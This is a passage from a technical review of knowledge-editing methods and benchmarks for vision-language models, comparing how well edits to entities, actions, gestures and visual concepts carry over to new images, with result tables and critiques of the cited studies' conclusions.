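VICE carried edits over to new pictures better than LiveEdit in most settings. After 1,000 edits to LLaVA-1.5, its image generality was 12.7 points higher on the question-answering part of MMEdit, 3.9 points higher on the captioning part and 14.0 points higher on VLKEB. On MiniGPT-4, it led by 11.7 points on question answering and 6.9 on VLKEB. LiveEdit was better at reworded questions in some settings.

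Wang and colleagues also removed one component at a time, using LLaVA-1.5 and the question-answering part of MMEdit. These are the scores after 1,000 edits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VICE | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Without scope head | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Without image summaries | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
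| Without retrieved demonstrations | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The scope head mainly keeps edits from affecting unrelated pictures. Without it, VICE compares raw CLIP features, and some unrelated queries score almost as high as relevant ones. Retrieved demonstrations matter most for reliability.

Removing the image summaries lowered text generality by 42 points and image generality by 17. Wang and colleagues conclude that the summaries help an edit generalise by making the visual evidence explicit, but if that were their main effect, one would expect removing them to hurt performance on new pictures most. The summaries clearly help the model use the prompt, though perhaps not chiefly by directing it to the right part of the picture.

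The threshold gives more direct control over scope. At 0.50, VICE scored 98.4 for image generality but only 75.0 for image locality, because it applied edits too freely. At 0.65, it scored 96.9 for generality and 97.2 for locality. At 0.85, image generality dropped to 65.3 because VICE rejected many new pictures to which the edit should have applied.

With the threshold at 0.65, the scope head wrongly rejected 3.1% of second pictures and wrongly accepted 5.7% of unrelated picture queries. Both error rates are low, but the unrelated queries come from OK-VQA, a general collection of questions about photographs, so few of them are likely to resemble an edit as closely as a corner signal resembles an offside signal.

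### Which pictures does an edit cover?

Suppose an editor stores two edits, one about Messi and one about the offside signal, each with one picture. A new photograph of Messi in a suit at an airport has little in common with one of him on a pitch, but it shows the same face, and an encoder trained on captions has probably seen many faces paired with names. Whether the man in the photograph is Messi also has a definite answer that doesn't depend on the edit.

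For the signal, the match has to depend on the arms and flag, and the two pictures that caused trouble for the least-squares update do so here too. An encoder that summarises the whole scene may well rate a picture of the original assistant referee signalling a corner as closer to the stored picture than one of an offside signal in heavy rain.

With the same invented similarities as before, 0.4 for the picture in the rain and 0.9 for the corner, VICE's threshold of 0.65 would apply the edit to the corner but not to the offside signal in the rain. A threshold of 0.35 would apply it to both, and one of 0.95 would apply it to neither. No threshold in VICE or radius in GRACE gives the right result as long as the wrong picture is closer. Any editor that compares whole pictures has this problem. LiveEdit and MSCKE reduce it by using the question to select parts of the picture, although "What does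 this signal mean?" gives little help in finding the flag.

Parameter updates also have to get the scope right, even though they involve no explicit decision about it. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined only edits that a parameter-updating method had made successfully in LLaVA-1.5. Of these, 28.6% failed on reworded questions or new pictures within the edit's scope, 7.2% changed answers to unrelated inputs, and another 2.0% did both.

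Even a perfect comparison of pictures would not determine how widely an edit to a category should apply. *BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit to a name, made with a photograph of a cat. With the same photograph, the edit could cover one animal if the name belongs to that cat, every cat of the breed if it is a breed name, or all cats if it is the species name.

Guo and colleagues used editors that ignore such differences to make a model call HP computers Lenovo. With IKE, the model also answered "Lenovo" for a Dell computer and even for a completely black picture. With GRACE, it answered "Lenovo" for the original photograph but still answered "HP" for another HP computer.

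BalancEdit keeps GRACE's idea of keys with radii, but it sets each radius separately when it makes the edit. The value it stores is a fine-tuned copy of a whole layer. To set the radius, it measures two distances from the key: one to the same picture with a reworded question, which should be inside the scope, and one to a black picture, which should be outside. The radius is a weighted average of the two,

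$$\varepsilon=\alpha\,d_{\text{reworded}}+(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{black}}$$

The paper's formula swaps α and 1 − α, but its results fit this version. On MiniGPT-4, α = 0 gave 95.19% image generality and 16.30% locality, while α = 1 gave 24.22% image generality and 100% locality. Guo and colleagues choose α once for each model, using five unrelated examples.

BalancEdit's compromise between generality and locality shows in its results on OKEDIT, a benchmark introduced in the same paper with more difficult unrelated questions. On BLIP-2, BalancEdit reached 65.38% image generality and 61.18% locality, compared with 28.30% generality and 94.48% locality for GRACE, and 99.66% generality and 13.29% locality for IKE. BalancEdit's locality also falls as edits accumulate and more unrelated queries happen to fall within an edit's radius. In a test on MiniGPT-4, locality was 54.40% with single edits and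 46.25% after 50 sequential edits.

The radius is specific to each edit, but neither distance measures how much a category's members vary. Rewording the question leaves the picture unchanged, so it doesn't show how different another cat of the same breed might look. A black picture is also very different from a near miss. For the offside edit, BalancEdit would set the radius without comparing the stored picture with a second offside signal or a corner.

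## Do edits of relations and actions carry over to new images?

Zhou and colleagues tested the same editors on entities, relations and actions using M2Edit, a benchmark they built for this comparison. All its edits are counterfactual, and most of the new answers are a single word.

| Kind | Samples | Source | Example edit | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 35,673 | Oven, pictures linked to Wikipedia entries | A capybara becomes a koala | Another picture of a capybara |
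| Relation | 2,167 | FB15k-237-IMG, database facts with pictures from the internet | Francis Bacon's profession changes from scientist to actor | Another picture of Francis Bacon |
| Action | 4,557 | imSitu, pictures labelled with a verb and its participants | Running becomes sitting | Another picture of somebody running |

### What counts as the same thing

M2Edit's labels can mislead, because renaming capybaras counts as an entity edit but changes a visual concept. Zhou and colleagues kept only entities with one-word names, which favours categories over named people. Their relation edits use ordinary facts about named things from the database Freebase. These edits cover six relations, such as profession, but none between things in a scene, so M2Edit can't show whether edits of scene relations carry over to new images.

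The second images also differ in quality. The source of the relation data matched pictures to names automatically, and a search for Francis Bacon could easily return the twentieth-century painter instead of the philosopher. Zhou and colleagues screened their samples by hand, though, so they may have caught such mistakes.

For actions, almost everything else can differ between the picture used for the edit and a new one. If the edit uses a woman running in a park, the second picture might show a dog running on a beach, whereas two pictures of capybaras share at least the animal. The imSitu collection has 504 verbs with about 250 images each, according to *Augmenting Visual Question Answering with Semantic Frame Information* (2020), and each verb comes with roles such as agent, tool and place. Its creators wanted variety, and *Commonly Uncommon* (2016) counts some 11,000 different nouns filling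 those roles. Zhou and colleagues kept 47 verbs with clear definitions.

Some questions may describe people who aren't in the new picture, because the formula for image generality keeps the question fixed when the picture changes. A typical question asks what the [agent] is doing at [place] to move, with the two slots filled from the picture. If the first picture shows a woman outside and the second shows a man indoors, the question will still mention a woman outside unless it is reworded.

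### Reliability and image generality

These are the results on BLIP2-OPT, a version of BLIP-2 whose language model has 6.7 billion weights. Each pair of columns gives reliability, then image generality, in percent.

| Method | Entity, reliability | Entity, new image | Relation, reliability | Relation, new image | Action, reliability | Action, new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.2 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 12.4 | 80.6 | 12.4 |
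| KE | 74.1 | 60.8 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 85.4 | 45.2 |
| MEND | 90.7 | 67.4 | 80.4 | 55.3 | 98.2 | 51.4 |
| SERAC | 89.2 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 42.3 | 99.0 | 55.2 |
| ROME | 80.4 | 58.8 | 69.2 | 32.5 | 93.7 | 52.5 |
| MLE | 93.2 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 64.1 | 99.2 | 60.4 |

When MEND's edits are tested on a new image, scores fall by 23 points for entities, 25 for relations and 47 for actions. All three drops are smaller with MLE, but scores still fall by 39 points for actions, compared with 17 for entities. Rewording the question does far less harm. MEND's action edits still worked for 96.5% of reworded questions, so they fail because of the change of image.

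With MEND, scores drop by similar amounts for entities and relations, but fewer relation edits succeed in the first place, so their scores have less room to fall. With ROME, the drop is 37 points for relations and 22 for entities, so the similarity depends on the method. On new images, relations score lower than actions with KE, SERAC and ROME, and only about four points higher with MEND and MLE. One possible reason for the low scores is that the model has to recognise the same person in a second photograph, and BLIP-2 may not know many of these people.

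The ranking of entities, relations and actions changes when many edits are made at once. After a batch of 500 edits to BLIP2-OPT, MLE's image generality was 46.3% for entities, 43.3% for relations and 54.8% for actions. Compared with single edits, the score fell by 30 points for entities and by less than six for actions. MEND and ROME also did better on actions than on entities in this setting, on both BLIP2-OPT and MiniGPT-4.

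Zhou and colleagues don't explain this, but the benchmark's small number of verbs may be one reason. It has only 47, so a batch of 500 contains about ten pictures of each action on average. If all the pictures of running get the same new answer, each edit helps the others. The entity edits are spread over 877 entities, so most would get little of this help. Action edits may therefore be weak partly because they are made with a single picture, which gives the model little information about which features of the scene matter.

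### How MLE chooses what to edit

MLE changes one layer in each of the model's three parts, and different edits can use different layers. It has to find good combinations beforehand, from training examples:

1. A vision-language model turns each training example into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm, K-means, uses these to pick 50 representative examples.
2. For each representative, MLE tries out edits with different combinations of one language-model layer, one encoder layer and one connector layer. It keeps the combination with the best edit score.
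3. When a new edit arrives, MLE finds the most similar representative and uses its three layers. It applies the least-squares update to the language model first, then to the encoder, then to the connector.

The edit score is the harmonic mean of reliability R, image generality G_image, text generality G_text and locality L:

$$\text{Edit score}=\frac{4}{\frac{1}{R}+\frac{1}{G_{\text{image}}}+\frac{1}{G_{\text{text}}}+\frac{1}{L}}$$

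The edit score is a harmonic mean, so one low result lowers it sharply. Scores of 100, 100, 100 and 25 give an edit score of 57, compared with an ordinary average of 81. Since image generality is often the lowest of the four scores, the search tends to select layers where an edit carries over to new images.

The search can require a lot of computation. A model with 30 language-model layers, 40 encoder layers and 12 connector layers has 14,400 combinations, so trying them all for 50 representatives would take 720,000 edits.

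MLE beat the best competing method on image generality by 4.4 to 10.8 points across BLIP2-OPT and MiniGPT-4. The gains were smallest for actions, at 5.2 and 4.4 points, although actions had the most room for improvement. On the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA, the largest LLaVA model tested, MLE was only 0.3 to 1.4 points ahead of MEND on the single score reported for each kind of knowledge.

### Where the three kinds of knowledge seem to be

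Zhou and colleagues argue that editing a single fixed layer works poorly for these edits because the model stores different kinds of knowledge in different places. Their main evidence comes from causal tracing, the noise-and-restore procedure that Meng and colleagues used to choose where ROME edits a model. Zhou and colleagues add the noise to the image instead of the subject's name.

In BLIP2-OPT's language model, the states that mattered for entities and relations were in earlier layers, and the states that mattered for actions were in later layers. MLE's search gave a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues divided the language model into four consecutive groups of layers, and edits usually worked best in the first group for entity examples, the second for relation examples and the third for action examples.

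Zhou and colleagues also tested MLE while editing only one part of the model at a time. For all three kinds of knowledge, editing the language model alone worked better than editing the encoder or the connector alone. The choice of part mattered least for entities and most for actions, and they conclude that action knowledge is mostly in the language model while entity knowledge is more scattered. They report only the combined edit score for this test, so it doesn't show which part of the model helps with new pictures.

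The tracing result for relations is hard to interpret because noise in a photograph of Francis Bacon hides who he is but leaves the word "profession" in the question. Restoring the right state therefore shows where the model uses his identity, which would explain why the results for relations look so much like those for entities. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, added noise to the relation words instead. In two text-only models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they found strong effects in higher MLP layers and in the middle and upper attention layers.

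Tracing with noise can also fail completely on pictures. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tried it on LLaVA, adding noise to all 576 inputs that represent the picture and to the words that refer to it. No restored state brought the answer back, even when they restored ten layers at once. They got clear results only when they changed the wording instead of adding noise, for example from "this building" to "Taj Mahal", so that the question no longer depended on the picture. With this method, they found that the important MLP layers in LLaVA were the first four.

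### Does the location of knowledge show where to edit it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits did not work better at layers with strong tracing effects, which are meant to show where a model stores a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

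ROME worked well at nearly every layer, including layers far from where tracing located the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their view, tracing shows which states carry a fact while the model produces its answer, but not where an edit will work best.

To make editing more like tracing, they also tried an artificial edit that makes the model give the true answer when noise is added to the subject's name, as in tracing. Tracing helped predict how well these edits worked, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

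Later results on text models are mostly consistent with this. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer for each edit and compared the best one with a single layer used for all edits. The single layer was usually almost as good. With Llama-2-7B on one set of facts, it reached 96.67% reliability, against 96.91% for the best layer for each edit. The best single layer depended on the model but hardly on the dataset. Layers chosen by tracing did better than random ones, but usually worse than layers chosen with a gradient-based method.

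*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) in which even accurately locating the knowledge did not predict the better place to intervene. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) is more favourable to localisation, noting that studies of editing and unlearning often report much better results at located sites than at random ones. It suggests that this holds for factual knowledge in MLP layers because those layers change little during further training.

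None of this undermines MLE as a method, because it chooses its layers by trying edits and keeping what works, not by tracing. This is close to the approach that Hase and colleagues' results point to. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) took a similar approach for text, searching over groups of layers and editing at the subject, verb or object.

There is weaker support for the claim that MLE works because it edits each kind of knowledge where the model stores it. Zhou and colleagues count the layers chosen by their search as further support for the tracing results, but a successful edit is poor evidence that the knowledge is stored where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) made a text model more truthful by training edits to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads using a test of where the model represents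 truthfulness, and the edits worked about as well as fine-tuning every head. Edits to 16 random heads were often just as effective.

Still, Hase and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict the pattern in M2Edit. They compared individual facts of one general type, while the M2Edit pattern is a difference between averages for three types. They also warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently, and an action in a picture differs greatly from a short sentence about where a university is. Running MLE with the same three layers for every edit would help test whether the separate locations matter. If it did as well on actions as the full method, they wouldn't matter much. The comparison with ROME can't show this, because ROME edits only the language model.

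Other work on vision-language models differs on which layers to edit. Basu and colleagues got their best results on LLaVA by editing the second layer of the language model, which raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on questions the model had got wrong. Editing middle and late layers also worked, but less well. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider only the second half of the language model and, for each edit, pick the layers whose MLPs most increase the probability of the new answer. Different models and update methods may explain these differing choices, but the results are also consistent with the idea that an edit can succeed in many places.

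The locations probably also change between models. M2Edit's tests used BLIP2-OPT, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, all from 2023 or based on designs from that time. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) examined how models judge spatial relations between objects in a picture, which M2Edit leaves out. The attention heads that mattered most for these judgments were in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, but in the middle to late layers of the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Anyone using MLE on a newer model would have to repeat the search for layers.

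## What happens when the edit is a rule or meaning described in free text?

Most edits in M2Edit replace one word with another, such as "running" with "sitting". In MMKE-Bench, the source of the offside example, the new content is a short description, which can cover what a gesture looks like, what it means and what happens next. Du and colleagues collected 2,940 of these descriptions for the benchmark, each with its own pictures, for a total of 8,363 images.

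| Kind | Pieces of knowledge | Used for testing | Images | Broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 1,591 | 955 | 3,534 | 10 |
| Visual semantic | 507 | 293 | 3,201 | 14 |
| User-specific | 842 | 511 | 1,628 | 9 |

The pieces outside the test set serve only to train editors that need practice edits, such as SERAC. Semantic knowledge has the fewest pieces but more than six images per piece, compared with about two for the other kinds.

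### Where the items come from

The entities come from the OVEN dataset, which M2Edit also used, and from MMpedia, a knowledge graph with pictures. MMpedia is very large, so Du and colleagues dropped entities whose Wikipedia summary had fewer than 40 words and kept the most popular tenth of each type. They also removed pictures that contained the entity's name, such as university logos, because a model could read the answer from them. The descriptions are Wikipedia summaries, and a language model shortened the long ones to under 100 words.

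The 14 semantic categories are human actions, everyday gestures, facial emotions, referee gestures, traffic police signals, traffic signs, animal body language, colours, textures, shapes, relationships between people and objects, social actions, layouts and art styles. The referee gestures come from sports including football, fencing and table tennis. Traffic signs, textures, emotions, art styles and relationships came from existing datasets, and most of the rest from Google searches. For referee gestures, Du and colleagues took frames from demonstration videos on YouTube and Bilibili. They wrote the descriptions from their own knowledge of the field or had a language model write them.

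The 293 test edits average about 21 per category, and Du and colleagues report only one score for all the categories combined. A method could do well on traffic signs and badly on animal body language without anyone noticing.

In the user-specific part, only two of the nine categories, personal items and pets, contain things that belong to somebody, and their pictures come from earlier research on personalised models. The other seven are actors, singers, cartoon characters, companies, universities, sports clubs and other organisations. A general model may already have learned about most of these, so the new information is their link to the user. For each item, Du and colleagues chose a relationship from a short list, such as "studied at" or "traveled to" for a university, and a language model wrote a description of the user's experience around it.

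### Turning an item into an edit

User-specific items need no further change. For the other two kinds, a language model rewrites the description to make key details false, and a randomly chosen picture of the same type replaces the original. For example, Zlatan Ibrahimović gets Wayne Rooney's photograph and a new nationality and club. An entity edit in MMKE-Bench therefore changes both appearance and facts, as the offside edit does.

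The rewriting prompt for entities requires at least four changed details. In its worked example, Microsoft moves to Chicago and sells Linux, the Chrome browser and the iPhone. The changes must be consistent with one another and cannot alter visible properties such as colour and shape, because the picture would contradict them. The next prompt breaks this rule by describing the sea bunny's black-and-white tentacles as red, and "red" is on the list of details to ask about.

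*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* criticizes the logical gaps that false edits leave. But it also notes that the same false edits can be used for every model, whereas a benchmark built from a model's own mistakes has to be different for each one.

A language model then writes the test questions. Some need no picture and measure text reliability. Others measure image reliability and refer to the subject only by its type, as in "the person in the image", so that the name doesn't reveal the subject's identity. The prompt asks for answers of one or two words. Although the edit is free text, the test therefore checks only single details, and a model can score well without being able to produce the whole description. This is much easier than UnKEBench, where the edited text model has to write out an entire passage.

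Du and colleagues reviewed the pictures, questions and answers by hand several times and corrected the errors they found. They don't report how much they corrected.

### Two tests of portability

The test for entities is a text-only question that combines two facts. A language model writes it from the false description and background information on the things the description mentions. The model picks one of those things, writes one question whose answer is that thing and another about the thing itself, then merges the two. For example, if the false description says Microsoft's browser is Chrome, and Chrome came out in 2008, the merged question is "When did Microsoft's well-known browser first come out?"

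This goes wrong if the second fact doesn't exist. In one of the prompt's inputs, the sea bunny's discoverer is an invented Kazuri Takahashi, but the background information describes Kazutoshi Takahashi, a real scientist. No model could answer a question about the first man's career if the expected answer came from the second man's biography, and only the check by hand would remove such questions.

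For semantic and user-specific knowledge, Du and colleagues use a composite picture instead. They take a picture of the edited gesture or object and put another of the same type next to it. They look for a visible difference between the two, such as hair colour or the shape of an object, and ask about it for the edited one. In the offside example, to name the colour of the referee's top, the model has to:

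1. connect the word "offside" with the signal's new appearance,
2. find the person making that signal,
3. read off the colour, without mixing up the two people.

For a user's mug, the first step would be to connect the user's description with that particular mug, and the remaining steps would be the same. Scores on this test and on the chain of facts are both called portability in the results, but they may not be comparable.

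### A second picture of the same thing

Du and colleagues tested five editing methods, with fine-tuning in two forms, on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. The next table shows the percentage of correct tokens for single edits to LLaVA-1.5. "Original" means image reliability and "new" means image generality.

| Method | Entity, original | Entity, new | Semantic, original | Semantic, new | User, original | User, new |
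|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language model | 49.54 | 49.30 | 48.28 | 47.49 | 47.80 | 48.56 |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 38.65 | 39.74 | 51.41 | 40.72 | 40.21 | 43.65 |
| IKE | 59.98 | 59.98 | 61.92 | 61.31 | 62.73 | 62.79 |
| SERAC | 35.02 | 34.98 | 29.97 | 29.17 | 36.29 | 36.67 |
| MEND | 47.21 | 46.58 | 46.64 | 45.90 | 45.14 | 44.86 |
| KE | 46.19 | 46.29 | 38.78 | 37.49 | 48.65 | 49.46 |

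These scores are far below those on older benchmarks, where the same model was almost perfectly reliable after its language model was fine-tuned. One likely reason is that the edit is a description and the question is about one detail in it, so even the reliability question requires the model to extract that detail. The fine-tuning settings may also matter, since only the last layer of the language model was changed, for 40 steps. Given Xiong and colleagues' results on text models, it is risky to treat one such baseline as the best that fine-tuning can do.

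Even before editing, LLaVA-1.5 also got 35.72% of tokens right for entities, 28.92% for semantic knowledge and 42.40% for user-specific knowledge. These are the text reliability scores for fine-tuning the connector, which can't affect a question without a picture. The facts were invented or private, so the model presumably got these tokens right from the wording of the questions, as on VLKEB.

SERAC's text reliability was almost identical, at 35.70%, 29.01% and 42.24%, which suggests that it hardly ever applied an edit. This could also explain its near-perfect locality, which Du and colleagues attribute to good retrieval, because an editor that rarely changes answers will leave unrelated ones alone too. Failed training is not an obvious explanation for the inactivity, since SERAC's loss on the semantic data fell close to zero. If SERAC was equally inactive on questions with pictures, its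 scores in the table are roughly those of the unedited model.

By that measure, fine-tuning the language model added about 18 points to the semantic score on both the original picture and a new one. IKE added 32 points on each. Excluding edits to the connector, no method lost more than 1.3 points on any kind of knowledge when the picture changed, and several gained slightly.

The exception is fine-tuning the connector on semantic edits, where the LLaVA-1.5 score fell from 51.41% to 40.72% without the original picture, losing nearly half of what the edit had added. The score also fell by about four points on MiniGPT-4 and three on BLIP-2. On the original picture, this method was second only to IKE for semantic edits on all three models, so the connector does seem a workable place to edit what a gesture means, but edits there depend more on the particular picture. Entity and user-specific scores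 didn't fall in the same way on LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because connector edits had added only about four points to begin with.

Du and colleagues conclude that these models can extract features that stay the same across pictures of one thing. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with M2Edit's results. MEND's action edits to BLIP-2 lost 47 points on a new image in M2Edit, while its semantic edits to a smaller version of BLIP-2 went from 30.79% to 31.11% in Du and colleagues' study.

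A difference in the questions would explain this better. In M2Edit, the model has to say what somebody is doing, which the picture shows. In MMKE-Bench, it has to supply a detail from the description, and the question stays the same when the picture changes. Because the model holds only one edit at a time, asking where play restarts after the gesture in the image may be enough to make it answer "the penalty spot", even if the referee is giving a different signal. Asking the same question about a picture of a corner signal would show whether the answer depends on the picture. MMKE-Bench's locality questions can't detect this problem because they are about other subjects. Even on those questions, IKE preserved only 19.44% of the model's answers about pictures after semantic edits.

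Some of the second pictures may also be very similar to the first. Two frames from one demonstration video can show the same person in the same room, rather than a different referee in different conditions. So the small losses in the table are good evidence that an edited answer persists when the picture changes, but weaker evidence that the model recognised the gesture.

### The composite picture

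These are the portability scores from the same experiments on LLaVA-1.5.

| Method | Entity, chain of facts | Semantic, composite picture | User-specific, composite picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language model | 41.23 | 14.48 | 13.11 |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 37.62 | 27.84 | 23.35 |
| IKE | 51.30 | 26.08 | 22.87 |
| SERAC | 40.24 | 20.73 | 13.63 |
| MEND | 41.83 | 23.29 | 14.49 |
| KE | 48.77 | 24.07 | 23.67 |

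(Du and colleagues' project page has 23.65 for the connector on user-specific edits, but the published average only works out with 23.35.)

After a semantic edit with IKE, LLaVA-1.5 got 61.31% of tokens right on a new picture of the same thing and 26.08% on the composite. Fine-tuning the language model instead gave 47.49% and 14.48%. IKE's score on the composite, called semantic portability, was lower on the other two models, at 10.50% on MiniGPT-4 and 5.03% on BLIP-2. Fine-tuning the language model scored 2.76% on BLIP-2.

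The models must often fail at something more basic than the first step, learning which signal is now called offside. They may misread a detail in a picture made of two, or fail to give it in the expected words. A model that had learned nothing about the signals could still pick one of the two referees at random and name the colour of his top. It would be right about half the time, yet no method got above 28%.

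Editing can make this worse. Fine-tuning the language model scored six points below SERAC on semantic edits and preserved only 16.11% of answers about unrelated pictures, so the edit probably did harm. A model trained for 40 steps on a description of the offside rule may well bring up the penalty spot when asked about a shirt.

The entity scores look much better but have a similar weakness. If SERAC's 40.24% is close to the unedited model's score, fine-tuning the language model added only about one point and MEND less than two, so most of the fine-tuned model's 41.23% doesn't show that it used the new fact. Only IKE and KE made a clear difference, adding 11 and 9 points respectively.

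Du and colleagues conclude from results like these that semantic and user-specific knowledge is harder to edit than entity knowledge, citing lower reliability as well as lower portability. The claim about reliability doesn't hold for LLaVA-1.5. Averaged over the six rows, image reliability was 46.1% for entities, 46.2% for semantic knowledge and 46.8% for user-specific knowledge. On MiniGPT-4, semantic edits scored about two points higher than entity edits. Text reliability on LLaVA-1.5 was about four points lower for semantic knowledge than for entities, but the unedited model started seven points lower. The one large difference in image reliability is on BLIP-2, where user-specific edits averaged 22.5% and entity edits 31.3%. The claim therefore rests mostly on portability, which means it rests on the composite picture.

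### Later use of the semantic items

Few later results are available to check these against. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), a benchmark of 1,573 items about conflicting knowledge, reuses the semantic items on everyday gestures, body actions, emotions and symbols from earlier editing data, apparently MMKE-Bench. It keeps them in their original form and doesn't edit any model.

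Evaluations of newer editing methods have returned to older tests. Wang and colleagues evaluated VICE on MMEdit, VLKEB and their own set of bird pictures. *Beyond Binary Edits Robust Multimodal Knowledge Editing with Adversarial Subspace Alignment* (2026) tested an add-on for existing editors on the two tasks in MMEdit. Referee gestures would have been an obvious test for both methods, because both are meant to make edits carry over better and VICE in particular is designed to tie an edit to the right part of the picture.

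## Can an edit teach a model what a visual concept looks like?

The gesture edits in MMKE-Bench left it unclear whether an edited model recognises the new signal or just repeats an answer to a familiar question. Editing a visual concept such as the nadaswaram requires recognition, because the model must learn from one photograph to name nadaswarams it has never seen. Researchers first studied a version of this problem without pictures, by changing what a category means and checking whether the model then put different things in it.

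### Changing a definition in a text-only model

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConceptEdit, a dataset of 452 concepts and 8,767 examples of them from the database DBpedia. Each edit keeps a concept's name but gives it another concept's definition. For instance, "military person" comes to mean someone who rides racehorses.

After this edit, the model should no longer count a general as a military person. Wang and colleagues ask the model before and after each edit whether an example t belongs to the concept, and score a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Their measure, instance change, is the average difference:

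$$\text{Instance change}=\mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[I_{\text{before}}(t\in C)-I_{\text{after}}(t\in C^{*})\bigr]$$

C is the concept with its old definition and C* the concept with its new one. An example that leaves the category scores 1, one whose status doesn't change scores 0, and one that joins scores −1. (The paper's formula puts an indicator function around the difference, but its results include negative scores, so it must use the plain difference.)

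The table gives the results in percent for edits that took the new definition from the same broad class.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, reliability | LLaMA-2-7B, instance change | Mistral-7B, reliability | Mistral-7B, instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.66 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 92.46 | 32.74 | 96.47 | 10.62 |
| MEMIT | 91.18 | 30.75 | 95.24 | 16.81 |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.20 | 3.76 | 90.22 | 0.44 |

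Fine-tuning changed LLaMA-2's answer about whether an instance belongs to a concept in only three of 452 cases, although the model could usually write out the concept's new definition. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 366 of the model's definitions closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the old one.

A correct edit may get less than a perfect score, since a new definition from the same class may still fit some of the old examples. The yes-or-no answers are also unreliable in weaker models. GPT-J scored −18.14 with the definition in the prompt because it rejected some examples before the edit and accepted them afterwards.

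In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) worked in the other direction. They changed a thing's category, for example by making a cobra a dog, and asked multiple-choice questions about properties that should change as a result, such as whether it barks. Putting the new category in the prompt worked best, with 47% of answers correct, compared with 43% for ROME and 23% for fine-tuning, which is about chance. People got 86%. Prompting did far better here than in ConceptEdit, perhaps because the prompt and the question are about the same thing.

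ConceptEdit is still used, for instance in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), but it can't show whether a model has learned what something looks like.

### Known by name but not by sight

CulturalBind, the benchmark from *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, pairs 1,090 cultural concepts with 3,216 photographs. The concepts come from 14 regions and include dishes, animals, instruments, artefacts, traditions and sports. Food and drink make up almost 40%. African regions have few concepts because Wikipedia and Wikidata have little coverage of them.

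The researchers left out individual people and places, and kept only concepts with at least two photographs. GPT-5.2 then removed pictures that showed the concept's name in writing, and atypical or heavily obscured examples. A photograph of a nadaswaram half hidden by a microphone, for example, would probably have been removed. This filtering keeps the answers clear but makes the test easier than real use.

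GPT-5.2 used each concept's Wikipedia page to write about five questions on its appearance and five on its background. The background questions come in two versions. For example, one asks in which region musicians commonly play the nadaswaram at weddings, and the other shows a picture and asks the same about "this wind instrument". These are some of the scores before any editing, in percent.

| Model | Describes concept from name | Names concept from picture | Background question with name | Background question with picture only |
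|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 23.9 |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 60.9 | 25.7 | 38.9 | 20.1 |

The first two scores differ partly because a rough definition is enough for the description, while full marks for recognition require the specific name. The background questions give a fairer comparison because both versions ask for the same fact. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL scored 39.3% with the name alone, 39.7% with the name and the picture, and 24.3% with the picture but no name. Adding the picture to the name did not lower the score, so the model must have failed to recognise what was in the picture when the name was missing.

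GPT-5.2 had the largest drop on these questions, 27.5 points, but the way the benchmark was built may have inflated that drop. The researchers removed questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture, which probably lowers its picture-only score more than other models' scores.

Larger models don't close the gap. Going from the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL added 21 points for descriptions but less than two for recognition.

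Being able to describe a concept is also a weak guide to recognising it. GPT-5.2 recognised 41.0% of the concepts it could describe and 18.8% of those it couldn't. (Both figures are below its overall score, so the paper presumably averages them differently.) The correlation between the two abilities was 0.177 for GPT-5.2 and between 0.16 and 0.37 across all the models. The paper finds it notable that some of the strongest models have the lowest correlations, but there is a simple statistical reason for this. The correlation is

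$$r=\frac{m_1-m_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

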